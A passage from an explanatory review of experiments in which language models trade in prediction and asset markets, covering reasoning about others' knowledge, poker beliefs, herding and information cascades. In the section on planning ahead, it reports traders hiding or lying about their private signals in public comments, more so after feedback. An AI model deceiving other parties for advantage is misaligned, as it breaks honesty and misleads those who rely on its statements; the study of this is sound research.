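The second trader sees A and C. This table shows what the second trader should do in each case, after a first price of 0.50:

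| A and C | The second trader's reasoning | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed | The answer is Yes only if B failed | 0.50 |
| Only A passed | B must have passed, or the first price would have been 0, so the answer is Yes | 1 |
| Only C passed | The answer is Yes only if B passed | 0.50 |
| Both failed | The answer is No | 0 |

A price of 0.50 is therefore correct only if C passed. The second trader leaves the price unchanged, so anyone who follows the reasoning can infer that country C passed. The third trader, who already knows that A and B passed, can conclude that all three did. The answer is No, and the price should drop from 0.50 to 0.

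We can check that this contract is separable by giving each trader a score of −1 for seeing two passes, 4 for seeing one pass and one failure, and −10 for seeing two failures. The scores add up to −3 if all three countries passed, 7 if two passed, −2 if one passed, and −30 if none passed. The total is positive only when two countries passed, which is when the contract pays.

Galanis adapted this structure from a logic puzzle called "dirty faces" or "muddy children". *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces its origins through two centuries of logical and literary publications. In one version, three girls wear red hats, and each can see only the other two. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red, which they all knew already, and then asks each girl in turn whether she knows her own colour. The first says no, so the other two hats can't both be white. The second also says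 no. If the third hat were white, the second girl would have known hers was red, so the third girl can conclude that her own hat is red. In the market, a price of 0.50 takes the place of "I don't know".

### How often the price was right

Galanis ran 4,076 markets. The first 1,772, in January 2026, used eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and two small open models. Another 1,728 used the same models and added feedback from the first group. The last 576, in April 2026, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models available.

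In the January markets without feedback, the median final price gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1 in the Easy and Medium structures, 0.73 in the Hard structure and 0.5 in the Very Hard structure. Because medians don't show how the failures differ, Galanis also sorted markets by their final price. He counted a market as successful if the price ended within 0.1 of the true value, undecided if it ended within 0.1 of 0.50, and confidently wrong if it ended more than 0.9 from the true value. The table shows the percentage of markets in each category, in that order. The remaining markets ended at prices outside these ranges.

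| Structure | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69, 4, 6 | 66, 4, 0 | 81, 0, 0 |
| Medium | 69, 5, 15 | 87, 3, 1 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Hard | 44, 8, 26 | 44, 8, 16 | 51, 8, 19 |
| Very Hard | 19, 38, 30 | 22, 56, 9 | 17, 66, 10 |

The perfect April result in the Medium structure is weak evidence that these models can infer what other traders know from prices. The third trader knows that country C failed, which settles the answer, and also makes the last trade in every market, so the final price will be correct if that trader acts on its own signal. For the same reason, many of the January failures in this structure weren't failures to interpret other traders. In 9% of the three-round markets, the final price implied near certainty in the wrong answer, although the last trader knew the right one and had not spent any cash.

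The Hard structure is more informative because the third trader has to learn something from the price. The inference is fairly simple. Anyone who saw a failure would have pushed the price to 0, so if the price stayed well above 0, nobody saw one. The third trader has to think about the two other traders, but not about what they think of each other. The April models still succeeded only about half the time, and they were confidently wrong slightly more often than the best January teams.

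In the Very Hard structure, the April models succeeded no more often than the January models. The main change is that prices near 0.50 replaced confident errors. Traders lose less money this way, but the change doesn't help someone looking at the price to learn the answer. The average squared error in the April markets was between 0.26 and 0.36, depending on the number of rounds, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored.

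The signals were the same in every market of a given structure, so the answer was always Yes in the Hard structure and always No in the Very Hard one. A team that habitually bought Yes would look skilled in the Hard structure and unskilled in the Very Hard one. This seems to have happened with the least capable January teams, whose prices drifted towards about 0.75 in both. Galanis attributes their apparent success in the Hard structure to noisy trading. The fixed answers also make it impossible to check whether the prices were calibrated.

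### Messages, instructions and feedback

Galanis varied several other features of the market and found that most had no detectable effect on accuracy:

- whether traders could post public comments
- whether the prompt told them to maximise profit for the current round or over all rounds
- whether the market lasted three, six or nine rounds
- whether they received feedback from earlier markets.

These results fit the theorem, but they don't show that the traders were rational. When traders already infer everything from prices, comments add no information. In the Very Hard structure, though, the traders mostly failed to make these inferences, and three honest comments would have given everyone the answer. The comments didn't help because traders often didn't share their signals.

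The null results also differ in strength. Galanis estimates that he could have detected an effect of comments on the average logarithmic error as small as 0.83, well below the difference of 6.7 between the Easy and Very Hard structures. For the number of rounds, the smallest detectable effect was about 2.

The feedback gave traders their own and their rivals' capability scores, the difficulty of their market, the position in the trading order that had been most profitable, and a list of factors that had made no difference. It did not explain how to infer a signal from a price, so it is unsurprising that accuracy did not improve.

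The starting price had no clear effect on average, but in the Very Hard structure, markets that opened closer to the right answer, at 0.30, had worse extreme errors. This could be because traders confused the direction of a price change with the price level. From 0.30, a first trader who prices the contract correctly has to buy Yes shares to reach 0.50, which a careless observer would take as evidence for Yes. From 0.70, the same trader has to sell, which happens to point towards the right answer.

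Galanis also used the comments to study whether traders plan ahead. A trader who will trade again has a reason to hide its signal, because others could trade on it first. After its last trade, it loses nothing by telling the truth. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash classify each public comment as revealing, withholding or lying about the trader's signal.

Traders were most secretive in round 1 and noticeably more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which markets could end. The models seem to have responded to rounds that sounded final without working out when they would last trade. The extra honesty in rounds 3 and 6 appeared even in nine-round markets, where the trader would trade again and should have stayed secretive. The first and second traders showed little or no extra honesty on their own final turns, such as rounds 7 and 8 of a nine-round market. The third trader always moved in rounds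 3, 6 and 9, so that position could explain some of the pattern, but it doesn't explain why the other two weren't more honest on their last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them.

The feedback did raise the odds of a more secretive or dishonest comment, by a factor of about 2.4, possibly because traders learned from it that public comments don't affect accuracy. Galanis also counts it as a sign of hoarding information that private notes averaged about 84 words and public comments about 40. This is weaker evidence, since a private note can be longer simply because it contains the calculations.

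### Who made money

In an LMSR, the traders' combined profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the answer. If the traders had moved the price all the way to its true value, they would have made an average of £25 each. Instead, they lost an average of £46 each. Of the eight January models, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit on average.

Galanis measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. The January teams ranged from 7 to 46 on this index. Each additional point on a trader's own score was associated with £14 more profit, and each additional point on the team's average with £11 less. Raising one trader's score by a point also raises the team average by a third of a point, so that trader's net gain is about £10. If all three traders improve by a point, each gains only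 about £3. Most of the advantage of a better model therefore comes from being better than the other traders.

Profits also depended on the order of trading. First traders lost an average of £58 and second traders £100, while third traders made £20. The third trader has an advantage even with perfect play, because they see two earlier trades, but with perfect play traders in all three positions would have made a profit on average.

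These losses are smaller than the reported prices imply. For a mean logarithmic error of 5.18, the LMSR formula gives an average loss of about £148 per trader, three times the reported figure. Rounding extreme prices to exactly 0 or 1 in the records may explain the difference, since it would inflate the logarithmic error without affecting profits. The medians and the percentages in the table don't have this problem.

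### A limit of reasoning, or of trust?

Galanis concludes that the models, much like people, struggle when a market requires more than two levels of reasoning about others. In a 2001 laboratory version of the dirty faces game, almost everyone answered correctly in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the solution took more steps. A 2015 experiment estimated that 93% of people choose rationally, but only 44% reason as though others are rational and know that others are rational too, and 22% go one level further. But no humans traded in Galanis's markets, so the comparison is between models and people doing different tasks.

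The models may also have had a good reason to stay near 0.50. In the Very Hard structure, the third trader's inference depends on the second trader having understood the first price. A second trader who ignores that price and uses only its own two signals would leave the price at 0.50 even if C had failed. Suppose the third trader thinks there is a probability e of this. After seeing the unchanged price, its probability of Yes should be

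e / (1 + e).

Let e be the share of traders in the second position who the third trader thinks would miss the inference. The third trader's correct price is 0 if e is 0, as in the theory, and 0.33 if e is 0.5. If e is at least two thirds, the correct price is 0.40 or more, which Galanis would count as undecided. The market can succeed only if e is below about 0.11. Excellent reasoners who don't trust one another can therefore end up at the same price as poor reasoners.

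The traders' notes suggest that poor reasoning was at least part of the problem. Galanis found no sign in them that any model had recognised the puzzle, although each could describe it fairly accurately when he asked in a separate session. It would help to repeat the experiment with the first two traders replaced by programs that always trade correctly, and to tell the third trader so.

Logic puzzles come close to such a test, because the other participants never make mistakes. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, wrote 1,400 puzzles of the muddy children type, each with ten participants. Some used the classic stories and others new ones, such as gymnasts finding out who had reached a final. They asked the model for its answer in the first round in which a perfect reasoner could know it, so it couldn't copy one from earlier rounds.

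When every participant could see everyone else, as in the original puzzle, most of the models Gabay and colleagues analysed did well, even with the new stories. A model can solve this version with a simple formula once it recognises the type of puzzle. When each participant could see only a random selection of the others, the formula no longer worked and accuracy fell sharply for every model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers conclude that the models mostly match puzzles to familiar patterns and have limited ability to work out who knows what from scratch. The second version is also harder, so any reasoner that makes occasional mistakes would probably do somewhat worse on it.

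This helps explain the results in the Very Hard market. Its traders can see everyone's signal except their own, as in the familiar puzzle, but they see prices instead of hearing answers, so they have to interpret a price of 0.50 as "I don't know" before they can apply a known solution. Changing only the story didn't hurt most models' performance on the puzzles, so the difficulty in the market probably comes from interpreting prices, doubts about the other traders, or both.

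None of this points to a permanent limit. There are only eight possible combinations of signals, and a short program could solve the market by eliminating those that conflict with each price. Gabay and colleagues used such a program to generate their correct answers. The models in Galanis's April markets also have stronger successors now, which may well solve the Very Hard structure. But the progress from January to April was mostly in structures that require little reasoning about other traders, so a higher score on general benchmarks isn't enough to assume that a model can reason about what others know.

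### Reading an opponent in poker

A bet in poker, like a trade, is evidence of what the player knows, and its meaning depends on how the player would have bet with other cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, play two-player poker and state its beliefs about the opponent's hand. They compared 1,084 of these beliefs with two Bayesian benchmarks, one based only on the visible cards and the number of ways to deal the rest, and another that also took the opponent's actions into account.

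The model's beliefs were closer to the benchmark that ignored the opponent's actions. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a distance measure from 0 to 1, but statistically clear. The changes in the model's beliefs had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the changes a Bayesian would have made, and were three to six times too large. The model reacted to the opponent's actions, but the size of its reaction was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. A trader like this would make large trades after every price move, whether or not the move carried any information.

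The model also underestimated how common weak hands are, giving them a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the benchmark. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, and it would have distorted the model's beliefs even if the model had interpreted every bet correctly.

Ilanyan and Jain tested a single older model, and their second benchmark assumes that the opponent plays in a particular way. Someone who made a different but reasonable assumption would also disagree with the benchmark. This could explain some of the gap between the model's beliefs and the benchmark's, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation near zero.

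Other poker research suggests that models have trouble at several stages. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that language models played worse than CFR+, an older algorithm that computes a strategy close to equilibrium, partly because they misunderstood basic facts about the game. A bad decision therefore doesn't always come from misjudging the opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, which included a simplified form of poker, found that models often failed to choose the best action given their own beliefs, whether those were the beliefs they stated or the more accurate ones that researchers decoded from their internal activity.

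### A market less accurate than one trader

The markets in these experiments have a few discrete signals, which makes the correct inference exact but also makes each market a puzzle. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) uses a simpler kind of information. An event has a fixed probability, either 5% or 95%, which the traders don't know. Each of ten copies of GPT-5.2 starts with $10,000 and sees its own 200 random draws from that probability. A trader who sees 12 successes, for instance, should put the probability at about 6%. The ten copies then trade for ten rounds by posting offers to buy and sell.

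Maresca tested whether prices become less accurate when an event is far in the future. A trader whose money is tied up for two years gives up the return it could have earned elsewhere, so even someone who knows the price is wrong may not correct it. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which should reduce this problem. He varied the time until the event and whether positions earned interest, with 100 markets for each combination.

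| Time until the event | Interest on positions | Average error of final price, in percentage points | Share of wealth in contracts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 | 17% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 | 74% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait made prices less accurate by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed 83% of that effect. A theoretical model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. The effect on participation was much larger, so Maresca concludes that interest helps mainly by getting people to trade.

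The traders pooled their information poorly. The market price was off by at least 2.0 points in every condition, while a trader who relied only on its own 200 draws would have been off by about 1.2 points on average. Combining all 2,000 draws would have reduced the error to about 0.4, and averaging ten honest estimates would have done nearly as well.

Much of the error came from the trading itself. The final price differed from the traders' average stated probability by 1.5 to 2.3 points, even though they were free to trade on those probabilities. The error wasn't just due to which trade happened to come last, since the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell was equally inaccurate in the four-day markets without interest. Continued trading also moved the price further from the truth over the ten rounds in all four conditions.

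## Following or ignoring earlier traders

A trader who learns from other people's trades can give them too much weight or too little. Too much weight leads to herding, which means following earlier traders against one's own private signal. A contrarian trader trades against the majority whatever the signal. In both cases, the trade doesn't depend on the private signal, so anyone watching learns nothing new from it. A run of such trades is called an information cascade.

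Experiments on whether language models herd have had opposite results. In a market with prices, four models followed their private signals more often than financial professionals did, and in the main version of the experiment the models never herded. In an experiment with popularity counts but no prices, most models followed the crowd more than people had in a similar experiment.

Some behaviour only looks like herding. Traders that use the same model may all buy at once without following each other, and trend-followers react to past prices regardless of their own evidence.

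### When following the crowd pays

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and anyone can trade it at a fixed price of 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A signal for 100 multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3, and a signal for 0 divides them by 7/3.

If the first two traders follow their signals and both buy, the odds rise to about 5.4. A third trader with a bad signal divides this by 7/3 and gets 2.3, a probability of 70%, so this trader should buy too. The third trader would also have bought with a good signal, so later traders learn nothing from the purchase. The fourth trader and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third.

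Each of these traders is right to herd, but the group can still misjudge the asset's value. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two traders both get good signals. If a cascade starts whenever one side leads by two trades, about 16% of cascades are in the wrong direction, and later traders never correct them.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, proved that agents that see earlier actions but no price fall into cascades of this kind. Their agents read text with a language model but decide with a separate Bayesian program, so the proof doesn't show how a language model would act by itself.

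### Why a price removes the reason to herd

Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that the result changes if the price responds to trades. In their model, a market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given all earlier trades. A price of 80 therefore means an 80% chance that the asset is worth 100 rather than 0, or odds of 4 to 1.

A trader who sees this price and gets a bad signal divides the odds by 7/3, which gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of about 63%. This trader still thinks the asset is probably worth 100, but should sell because the price of 80 is higher than the asset's expected value of about 63. With a good signal, the probability would be about 90%, and the trader should buy.

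The price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so the trader's own signal is the only new information. A bad signal always puts the trader's valuation below the price, and a good one always puts it above. Traders therefore have no reason to herd, so their trades keep revealing their signals and no cascade starts.

This argument requires the market maker to interpret the trades as well as the traders do. Avery and Zemsky's second case drops that assumption by making it uncertain whether there has been any news. Suppose there is a 15% chance of news. If there is news, 95% of traders have a signal. Everyone else buys, sells or does nothing with equal probability.

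A trader with a signal knows that there has been news, so earlier trades were probably informed. The market maker doesn't know this, and gives each trade only a 14% chance (0.15 × 0.95) of being informed. For the market maker, the probability of a purchase is

0.14 × 0.7 + 0.86 × 1/3 = 0.39 if the asset is worth 100

0.14 × 0.3 + 0.86 × 1/3 = 0.33 if it is worth 0.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.17, so a purchase barely moves the price. A trader with a signal uses 0.95 instead of 0.14, which gives a ratio of about 2.26. The table shows how the two cases differ for a trader with a bad signal.

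| Purchases minus sales so far | Price, news certain | Trader's valuation | Price, news uncertain | Trader's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

A trader with a bad signal should sell when news is certain, because the trader's valuation is always below the price. When news is uncertain, the valuation rises above the price once purchases outnumber sales by two, and the trader should then buy despite the signal. Contrarian trading is never profitable in either case.

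The valuations in the table assume that earlier traders followed their own signals. If they were herding, their purchases carried no information, and a later trader should ignore them. Herding is therefore most profitable when few other traders do it.

### Four models in place of 32 professionals

In 2009 the economists Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment in which 32 people from financial firms in London traded in both of these markets, in groups of eight. In each round, everyone chose what to do after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then picked one person, drew a signal for them and carried out the trade they had chosen for that signal, which the others could see.

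Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all eight traders in its own markets. The prompt gave the rules, the current price, the trades so far, and the trader's own earlier choices and reasons. The table shows the percentage of decisions of each kind, as reported in the paper's revised version (Hansen and Lee, 2026).

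| Market and decision | Humans | Average of models | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News certain: follow either signal | 46 | 61 | 71 | 37 | 98 | 38 |
| News certain: follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20 | 29 | 11 | 45 | 0 | 61 |
| News certain: same trade for both signals | 19 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| News uncertain: follow either signal | 51 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
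| News uncertain: follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| News uncertain: same trade for both signals | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the models followed their signals 61% of the time in the first market and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade for both signals in 9% of decisions in the first market and 0% in the second. Hansen and Lee give a human figure of about 20%, which is closer to the result in the first market than to the 12% in the second. The professionals also refused to trade on either signal in 12% and 17% of decisions.

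Following the signal was rational only in the first market, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational" in both. In the second, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it. The professionals did little better. Hansen and Lee estimate that they herded profitably in 4% of decisions, out of roughly 40% where herding would have been more profitable.

### One rule behind both results

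The models followed their signals less in the market where doing so is always right than in the market where it is sometimes wrong. The mistake of ignoring earlier trades explains most of this pattern. A trader who considers only the signal values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one.

In the first market, a single purchase raises the price to 70. A trader who ignores history then sees no profit in buying, even with a good signal, and may not trade. After two purchases the price is 84, so this trader sells whatever the signal, which is contrarian trading. All the same-trade decisions the models made were of this kind. In the second market, the price moves so slowly that it passes 70 only when purchases outnumber sales by six. A trader who ignores history therefore follows the signal in almost every round.

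The models' explanations also suggest that they relied mainly on their own signals. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 to classify the explanations. In about 63%, the model had calculated the asset's value from the signal alone. Between 10% and 24%, depending on the market, mentioned earlier trades or the market trend. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, but these explanations match the trades. Unlike the other models, Llama 3 rarely calculated a value. It seems mostly to have bought on good signals and sold on bad ones, which happens to be the right strategy in the first market.

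In one round of the second market, purchases had outnumbered sales by three and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 after a bad signal and expected to gain about 32 by selling. With the earlier trades taken into account, the asset's expected value was 83, so the sale had an expected loss of 21, while buying would have had an expected gain of 21.

Hansen and Lee also ran a version with the price fixed at 50. This is the simplest test of whether a model learns from other traders, because the list of trades contains information that the price doesn't. Herding was the better choice in 38% of decisions, but the models followed their own signals in more than 99%. They ignored evidence in their prompt, just as the traders in Galanis's harder markets failed to infer information from the price.

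Ignoring the crowd costs the trader money, but it can make the price more accurate. In simulations of 100 rounds with uncertain news, Hansen and Lee found that prices quickly approached the true value when everyone followed their own signals. When everyone herded whenever it was profitable, the typical price reached the true value faster, but the average error never disappeared because some cascades began with wrong signals. A market of these four models might therefore price assets well even though its traders were missing profits. The simulations assume behaviour stays the same over 100 rounds, but the longest experiment lasted 20 rounds.

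The paper's 2026 revision and June 2026 conference slides still use the original four models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Filbry and colleagues found that newer reasoning models do much better on problems with stated likelihoods, so those models might not make this mistake. But more reasoning alone may not be enough, because Claude 3.7 ignored the earlier trades even with its extended thinking mode on.

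### Telling a model when to herd

A bank that used these models would presumably adjust them to make more money. To imitate this, Hansen and Lee added a line such as "it is optimal to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal" to the prompt whenever they calculated that herding was optimal. This gives the model the answer, which goes much further than instructing it to maximise profit.

In the market with uncertain news, the models now herded profitably in 47% of decisions, while herding was supposedly the better choice in 82%. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 mostly did as the prompt advised. Nova Pro never herded. It usually followed one signal and declined to trade on the other. The average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

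That gain is probably too large. Under Hansen and Lee's formulas, herding can't pay until one side leads by two trades, so it can pay in at most six of the eight rounds (75%). They report 87.5% for three of the four models, which suggests that the prompt sometimes recommended herding when it didn't pay. The payoff formula also counts every purchase as evidence of a good signal, even purchases by models that had just been told to ignore their signals.

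Hansen and Lee also told models to act as a professional trader, a robo-advisor or a rational agent maximising its payoff, but the results barely changed. Raising the exchange rate to a million pounds per unit also made little difference. The models could apply advice about when to herd at least some of the time, but a stronger incentive didn't lead them to work out when to herd without that advice.

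### When red means good

In the original experiment, a white signal was good and a blue one bad. Hansen and Lee tried green for good and red for bad, and the models behaved much as before. Then they swapped the two colours, so that red was good and green bad. The prompt stated what each colour meant, so the swap would not have changed the choices of a trader who used the stated probabilities.

In the market with uncertain news, the share of decisions that followed the signals fell from 99% to 51%. In 25% of decisions, the model sold on a good signal or bought on a bad one, which none of the models had done with the original colours.

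Results varied widely around the average. Claude 3.5 made all of the reversed trades and got every decision wrong. Llama 3 often bought on both signals, apparently because it still treated green as encouraging. Nova Pro mostly kept following the signals, and Claude 3.7, the most capable of the four, behaved much the same with either colour scheme. The problem may therefore be rarer in newer models. When it occurs, it is serious for a trader because the model misjudges the direction of the evidence as well as its strength.

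### Popularity without a price

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found much more herding in a setting without prices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 online experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song and were split into eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts, so the original researchers could check whether the same songs became popular in every world.

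Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, with only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw all the titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song to others. Each of 13 models filled 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the number of recommendations so far, with the songs in random order
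- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

That makes 168,480 agents in all. The researchers measured herding by comparing each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, s, with its share in the independent world, t. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of s log(s/t) over all songs, which is zero if the shares are identical.

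On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but the models differed widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was more than eight times the human level.

The table shows how a song's popularity in the influence worlds correlated with two possible predictors: its popularity in the independent world and its popularity among the first 30 agents or people in the same influence world. Each cell gives the correlation under weak influence, then under strong influence.

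| Population | Match with independent choices | Match with the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74, 0.56 | 0.32, 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.95, 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31, 0.12 | 0.79, 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the final ranking, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered. By contrast, GPT-5's choices under influence stayed closer to its independent choices than people's did to theirs, even though its divergence was about as large as people's.

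The two measures disagree partly because the models' independent choices were already concentrated on a few songs. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives great weight to gains by songs that start with almost no share. A song that rises from 0.1% to 5% adds about 0.20 to the total, while one that rises from 2% to 5% adds about 0.05. The models had more songs with almost no initial share than people did, so the "nine times" figure probably overstates the difference in herding.

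### Which cascades correct themselves

A popular song may lose its lead if later listeners don't like it. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half matched the independent ranking.

People's choices moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The models showed no consistent change, and under strong influence the average was close to zero. There was little sign that the models' cascades were correcting themselves, although they might have done so with more than 720 agents.

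More capable models were less susceptible to influence. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reasoning models also diverged less, but most of them had higher scores too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability.

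This suggests that current models would herd less on the same task. Their cascades still might not correct themselves, since even those of the less susceptible models did so unreliably.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is only qualitative. The models read lyrics instead of listening to recordings, recommended songs to others instead of downloading them for themselves, and had to pick exactly four songs, whereas people could try as many as they liked. When the researchers raised the number of picks to 12, the models herded less, so at least one of these differences matters. To learn how much of the gap comes from the models themselves, the researchers would need to have people do the models' version of the task.

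### Why the two experiments disagree

In Hansen and Lee's market with changing prices, models could see a price that rose as the asset became more popular. In the song experiment, popular songs cost no more than unpopular ones, so price didn't discourage agents from following the crowd. This resembles Hansen and Lee's fixed-price market, where herding can be profitable. But the models in that market still didn't herd, so the lack of a rising price can't fully explain the difference between the two studies.

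The song task also had no correct answer or payoff. An agent deciding whether to recommend a song has good reason to consider how many others have recommended it. The researchers can therefore show that the counts changed the models' choices, but not that each change was a mistake. In Hansen and Lee's markets, by contrast, one can calculate how much a trader should expect to lose by ignoring the crowd at the wrong time.

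The kind of evidence probably matters too. Hansen and Lee told each trader that its signal was 70% reliable, which was easier to turn into a probability than the list of earlier trades. In the song experiment, the agent at first had only a song's title and the counts to judge its quality by. Models may give most weight to whichever evidence is easiest to use. Neither study tested this directly, and the two studies used different models.

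Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Herd Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability it gave to each answer, and then told it that another agent had chosen a different answer. The model switched 48% of the time when the other agent had picked the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when it had picked the model's last choice. The model switched most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and already found the other one plausible.

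A Bayesian would show a similar pattern. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.5 and a second answer 0.3. If another agent's support for the second answer triples its odds against the first, those odds rise from 0.6 to 1.8, and the model should switch. If the probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.05, the odds would rise only to about 0.17, and the model should keep its first choice. Cho and colleagues call the model's probability for the other agent's answer its "perceived confidence" in that agent. "Plausibility of the answer" would be more precise, since the other agent expressed no confidence.

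Other results are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. The model switched more often when the prompt listed the agents who disagreed with it before those who agreed, although the information was the same. A trader with this sensitivity to order could react differently to two equivalent summaries of the same trades. Expertise also had only a modest effect. The model switched 55% of the time for an expert in the right field and 48% for an expert in another.

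Following others didn't always reduce accuracy. It did when researchers presented the model's second choice as another agent's answer, but that design guaranteed that the other agent was wrong whenever the model's first choice was right. In a separate test, five agents answered difficult questions, saw one another's answers, and then revised their own. When the agents also saw reasons and other details that encouraged switching, all five agreed on the correct answer 29% of the time, compared with 18% in the baseline. Telling the agents to be agreeable or stubborn had almost no effect on these questions.

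### Does the test create the herd?

*Herd Behavior* is one of the studies that *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) criticises for producing the behaviour they set out to measure. The latter paper lists six requirements for experiments that use models to simulate human groups: varied agents, real interaction, memory, neutral instructions, agents who don't recognise the experiment, and comparison with human data. An audit of 576 studies found that current models could identify the experiment from the prompts in 65% of cases. Conformity studies did particularly badly on the requirement that agents not recognise the experiment, with only 16% passing.

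A prompt stating how many agents chose each answer closely resembles a textbook conformity experiment, so a model may act out the known result. PIMMUR tested this by replacing the stated counts with a conversation, from which GPT-4o mini had to work out what the others believed. The model switched less often after the conversation. Its odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with stated counts, which would be the difference between switching 30% of the time and about 22%, for example.

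The reduction is meaningful, but it doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that herding was "likely a methodological artifact", because much of the effect remained. The conversation also changed the evidence, since an opinion the model has to infer is less certain than one stated in the prompt. A Bayesian might switch less often for that reason alone.

Hansen and Lee's prompts are easy to recognise as an experiment because they name the economics laboratory at University College London where the original took place. But models that remembered the theory should have herded when it was profitable, and these didn't. A vaguer memory that following the crowd is foolish would fit the results better, and the study can't rule it out. The question format may also have discouraged herding, because the models had to answer for a good signal and a bad signal side by side, which could lead them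 to give two different answers. The professionals faced the same format, however. The prompt's influence is clearest in the version that told models when to herd, since its results mainly show whether they followed advice.

The song experiment meets more of the requirements. The counts came from real choices by earlier agents, the agents had different profiles, and they weren't instructed to follow anyone. But each agent acted only once, so it had no memory, and the models may have recognised the well-known original experiment. These limits weaken the comparison with people but matter less for the finding that the models herd. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Stated counts are also a more realistic test for a trading agent than a conversation, because traders on an exchange see prices and volumes as numbers.

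## Price expectations and bubbles in asset markets

In the markets described so far, traders had different evidence about what an asset was worth. In the markets below, all traders know the same facts, so they can't learn anything new about the asset's value from its price. But they don't know how much others will pay for it.

In these markets, some language models keep the price almost exactly at fundamental value, while others produce bubbles, in which the price stays well above it. A model that prices the asset correctly when trading with copies of itself may still join a bubble when trading with other models.

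### What the stock is worth

The design goes back to a 1988 experiment by the economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams. In the version that Henning and colleagues used, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

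The fundamental value of a share is 14 in every round. In the last round, a share brings its holder an average dividend of 0.7 plus the buyback of 14, and 14 in cash grows to the same 14.7 at 5% interest. A share is therefore worth 14 before the last round, and repeating the calculation gives 14 for every earlier round. Dividing the expected dividend by the interest rate gives the same result (0.7 / 0.05 = 14). Without the buyback, the value would fall as fewer dividends remained. The buyback keeps the value constant, which makes mispricing easy to see.

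Someone who holds a share at a price of 20 gives up 1.0 in interest each round to earn an average dividend of 0.7. To break even, the holder needs the price to rise by 0.3 by the next round, and by slightly more in each round after that.

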